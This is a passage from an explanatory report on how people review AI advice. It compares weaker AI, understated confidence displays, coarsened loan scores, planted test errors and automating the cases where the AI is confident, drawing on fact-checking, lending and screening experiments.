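The newer AI is 13.1 points more accurate than the older one, but the accuracy of people who see its estimates rises by only 8.9 points. These people were slightly more accurate than the older AI but are less accurate than the newer one. Even the best division of cases between people and the newer AI is only 0.3 points more accurate than full automation, because people are barely more accurate than the AI on most of the cases left to them.

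The projection holds people's responses to each estimate fixed. With those responses fixed, more informative estimates can hardly lower the predicted accuracy, because V(x) is approximately convex.

Even if people stopped looking things up once their AI was usually right, the lost effort alone probably wouldn't cancel the benefit on this task. A person who simply accepted every answer from Sol would be right 86.4% of the time, more often than the projected 83.0%. The worst case is someone who stops looking things up but still overrules the AI on a hunch. This could happen, since the participants who said they hadn't used outside sources were the most overconfident.

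Sol's true error rate is probably lower than the table implies. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements where Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, Sol is wrong on about 5% of statements instead of 14%, and people have even less to add.

### Lowering the AI's accuracy

Some researchers argue that employers should sometimes prefer a weaker AI, because a more accurate one can reduce reviewers' effort. Their best argument is that errors give reviewers something to find, which keeps them in practice and makes it affordable to pay them for careful work. An employer can also gain from a less reliable AI in the model by Athey, Bryan and Gans.

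The flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues offers the most encouraging evidence. Operators whose automation alternated between high and low reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. The automation caught 72% on average, so together they caught at least 94%. With automation that always caught 87.5%, operators would have had to catch 55% of the remaining faults to match that. But the benefit came from changes in reliability, not from low reliability, and the groups were tiny. The recruiter experiment, which tested a consistently weaker AI, found no clear advantage in correct decisions.

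The employer has to weigh this uncertain benefit against the errors it has introduced on purpose. Suppose a reviewer with an 85% accurate AI catches 40% of its errors and overrides 5% of its good advice, for a joint accuracy of 86.75%. Switching to a 75% accurate AI adds ten errors per 100 cases. She then has to catch 62% of all errors to match her earlier accuracy, and even then she misses nearly four of the ten added errors. In hiring or medicine, those errors affect applicants and patients, who gain nothing from keeping her alert.

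Before giving staff worse advice, an employer can try asking them to be more critical of the advice they already get. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Earlier research on automation found that instructions don't prevent people from following a machine's bad advice, so this benefit may depend on the job or fade with time.

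An AI can also report lower confidence without being less accurate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They first practised alone, then saw predictions from a 94% accurate AI after each of their own judgements, and finally worked without it. One group saw probabilities that understated how often the AI was right, another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

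Only the group shown understated probabilities became better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence came closer to how often they were right. Their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. All three groups became slightly more accurate, with no detectable difference between them. Participants had already given their own answer when they saw the AI's, so the experiment can't show whether understated probabilities make people work harder. But overconfidence reduced the fact-checkers' accuracy far more than lost effort did, and understating the AI's probabilities can reduce overconfidence without adding errors.

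A display that understates the AI's probabilities may worsen decisions while the AI is in use, since people who already give its advice too little weight would probably give it even less. An employer might therefore use the understated display in training and show accurate probabilities in daily work.

### Giving less detailed advice

An AI can also keep its accuracy but reveal less of what it has calculated. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists, averaging 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real past applications. Each specialist decided on ten applications under each of five arrangements, in random order, and earned ten cents per correct decision. In three arrangements, the specialist learned only whether the AI's score was above or below a cut-off.

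| What the specialist saw from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

Theory had predicted that a cut-off of 50 would work best, because the AI on its own would approve anyone above it. That cut-off beat the full score by four points, while the other two did no better than having no AI.

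Hiding information can help when people give it too little weight. Suppose a loan specialist's own reading of an application suggests a 35% chance of repayment, and the AI's score is 55, meaning a 55% chance. If she treats the two as independent evidence, and good and bad loans are equally common, she estimates a 40% chance and denies the loan. Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50, and that applicants above 50 have an average score of 80. She estimates a 68% chance and approves the loan. Approving is the better decision because the AI's score already reflected everything she saw.

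Specialists with the cut-off of 50 spent about 43 seconds on each application, 7% less than those with the full score. They probably did better because they overruled the AI less often, not because they examined each application more closely.

The benefit of simplified advice depends on the person having little to add. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, eight percentage points more often than the specialists under even the best arrangement. Fact-checkers, who could find information that their AI lacked, showed no clear benefit from rougher estimates. In Dell'Acqua's model, a bare yes or no can do serious harm because it doesn't show which cases most need checking. Simplified advice therefore suits jobs in which a person must make the final decision for legal reasons but knows no more than the AI. American mortgage lending partly fits this description, because lenders remain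 liable for noncompliant loans even when an automated system recommended approval.

A different cut-off for each person might do better still. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculated that it would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, and they have registered an experiment to test it (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*). The employer would need a record of each person's past decisions and whether they were right.

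### Planting test cases

Airport security services superimpose images of weapons on X-rays of real bags, then tell the screeners which ones were fake. An employer could do the same with an AI's advice by showing reviewers some wrong recommendations on cases where the employer already knows the answer. Reviewers would regularly have errors to find, which is the main benefit of a weaker AI, and the employer could correct any planted errors they missed before those errors harmed anyone.

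Suppose an AI is 99% accurate and 5% of the cases a reviewer sees contain a planted error. About 6% of her cases then contain an error, instead of 1%. The visual-search experiments described earlier suggest that she will miss a smaller share of errors when they are more common. The planted cases add about 5% to her workload.

Planted errors also let the employer measure the reviewer's catch rate. Estimating it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors, or a month of work for someone who reviews 100 cases a day. Natural errors from the same AI would take five times as long to accumulate, and the employer would have to recheck every case to find the ones the reviewer missed.

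There is little evidence that planted errors improve how well people check AI advice. Yin and colleagues tested their payment scheme only in simulation, and Anthropic planted a dangerous command to measure testers' attention, not to improve it. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so reviewers could learn to recognise the tests and still miss real errors.

Reviewers may also become too suspicious. If the AI is very accurate, a small rise in how often they reject good advice would cancel the gain from catching more real errors. Any bonus for catching planted errors therefore needs a matching penalty for rejecting good advice.

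### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

The fourth option is to stop asking people to check advice they will usually be right to accept. In the fact-checking experiment, this raised joint accuracy and more than halved the time people spent. None of the other options has comparable evidence of improving both. In the pooled experiments on generative AI, dividing the work was also associated with better results.

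Leaving people only the cases where the AI's estimate is between 33% and 69% also addresses the loss of effort that a weaker AI is supposed to prevent. The AI's likelier answer is wrong between 31% and 50% of the time on these cases, so reviewers have good reason to think for themselves. The employer gets alert reviewers without introducing errors into the AI's advice. It may not need to show them the AI's estimate, since fact-checkers did almost as well on these cases without it.

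The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division would leave 86% of statements to the AI, including any it was certain about but got wrong. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. Where a confident error could be disastrous, the employer should set a stricter limit for automation or keep people working on such cases, even if that lowers average accuracy.

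The AI's confidence must also keep matching its accuracy, and this may change when the cases change or when applicants learn what the system rewards. An employer could check for this by having people review a random sample of the automated cases without seeing the AI's decisions. If the reviews revealed more errors than the AI's stated confidence implied, the employer would know it had automated too many cases.
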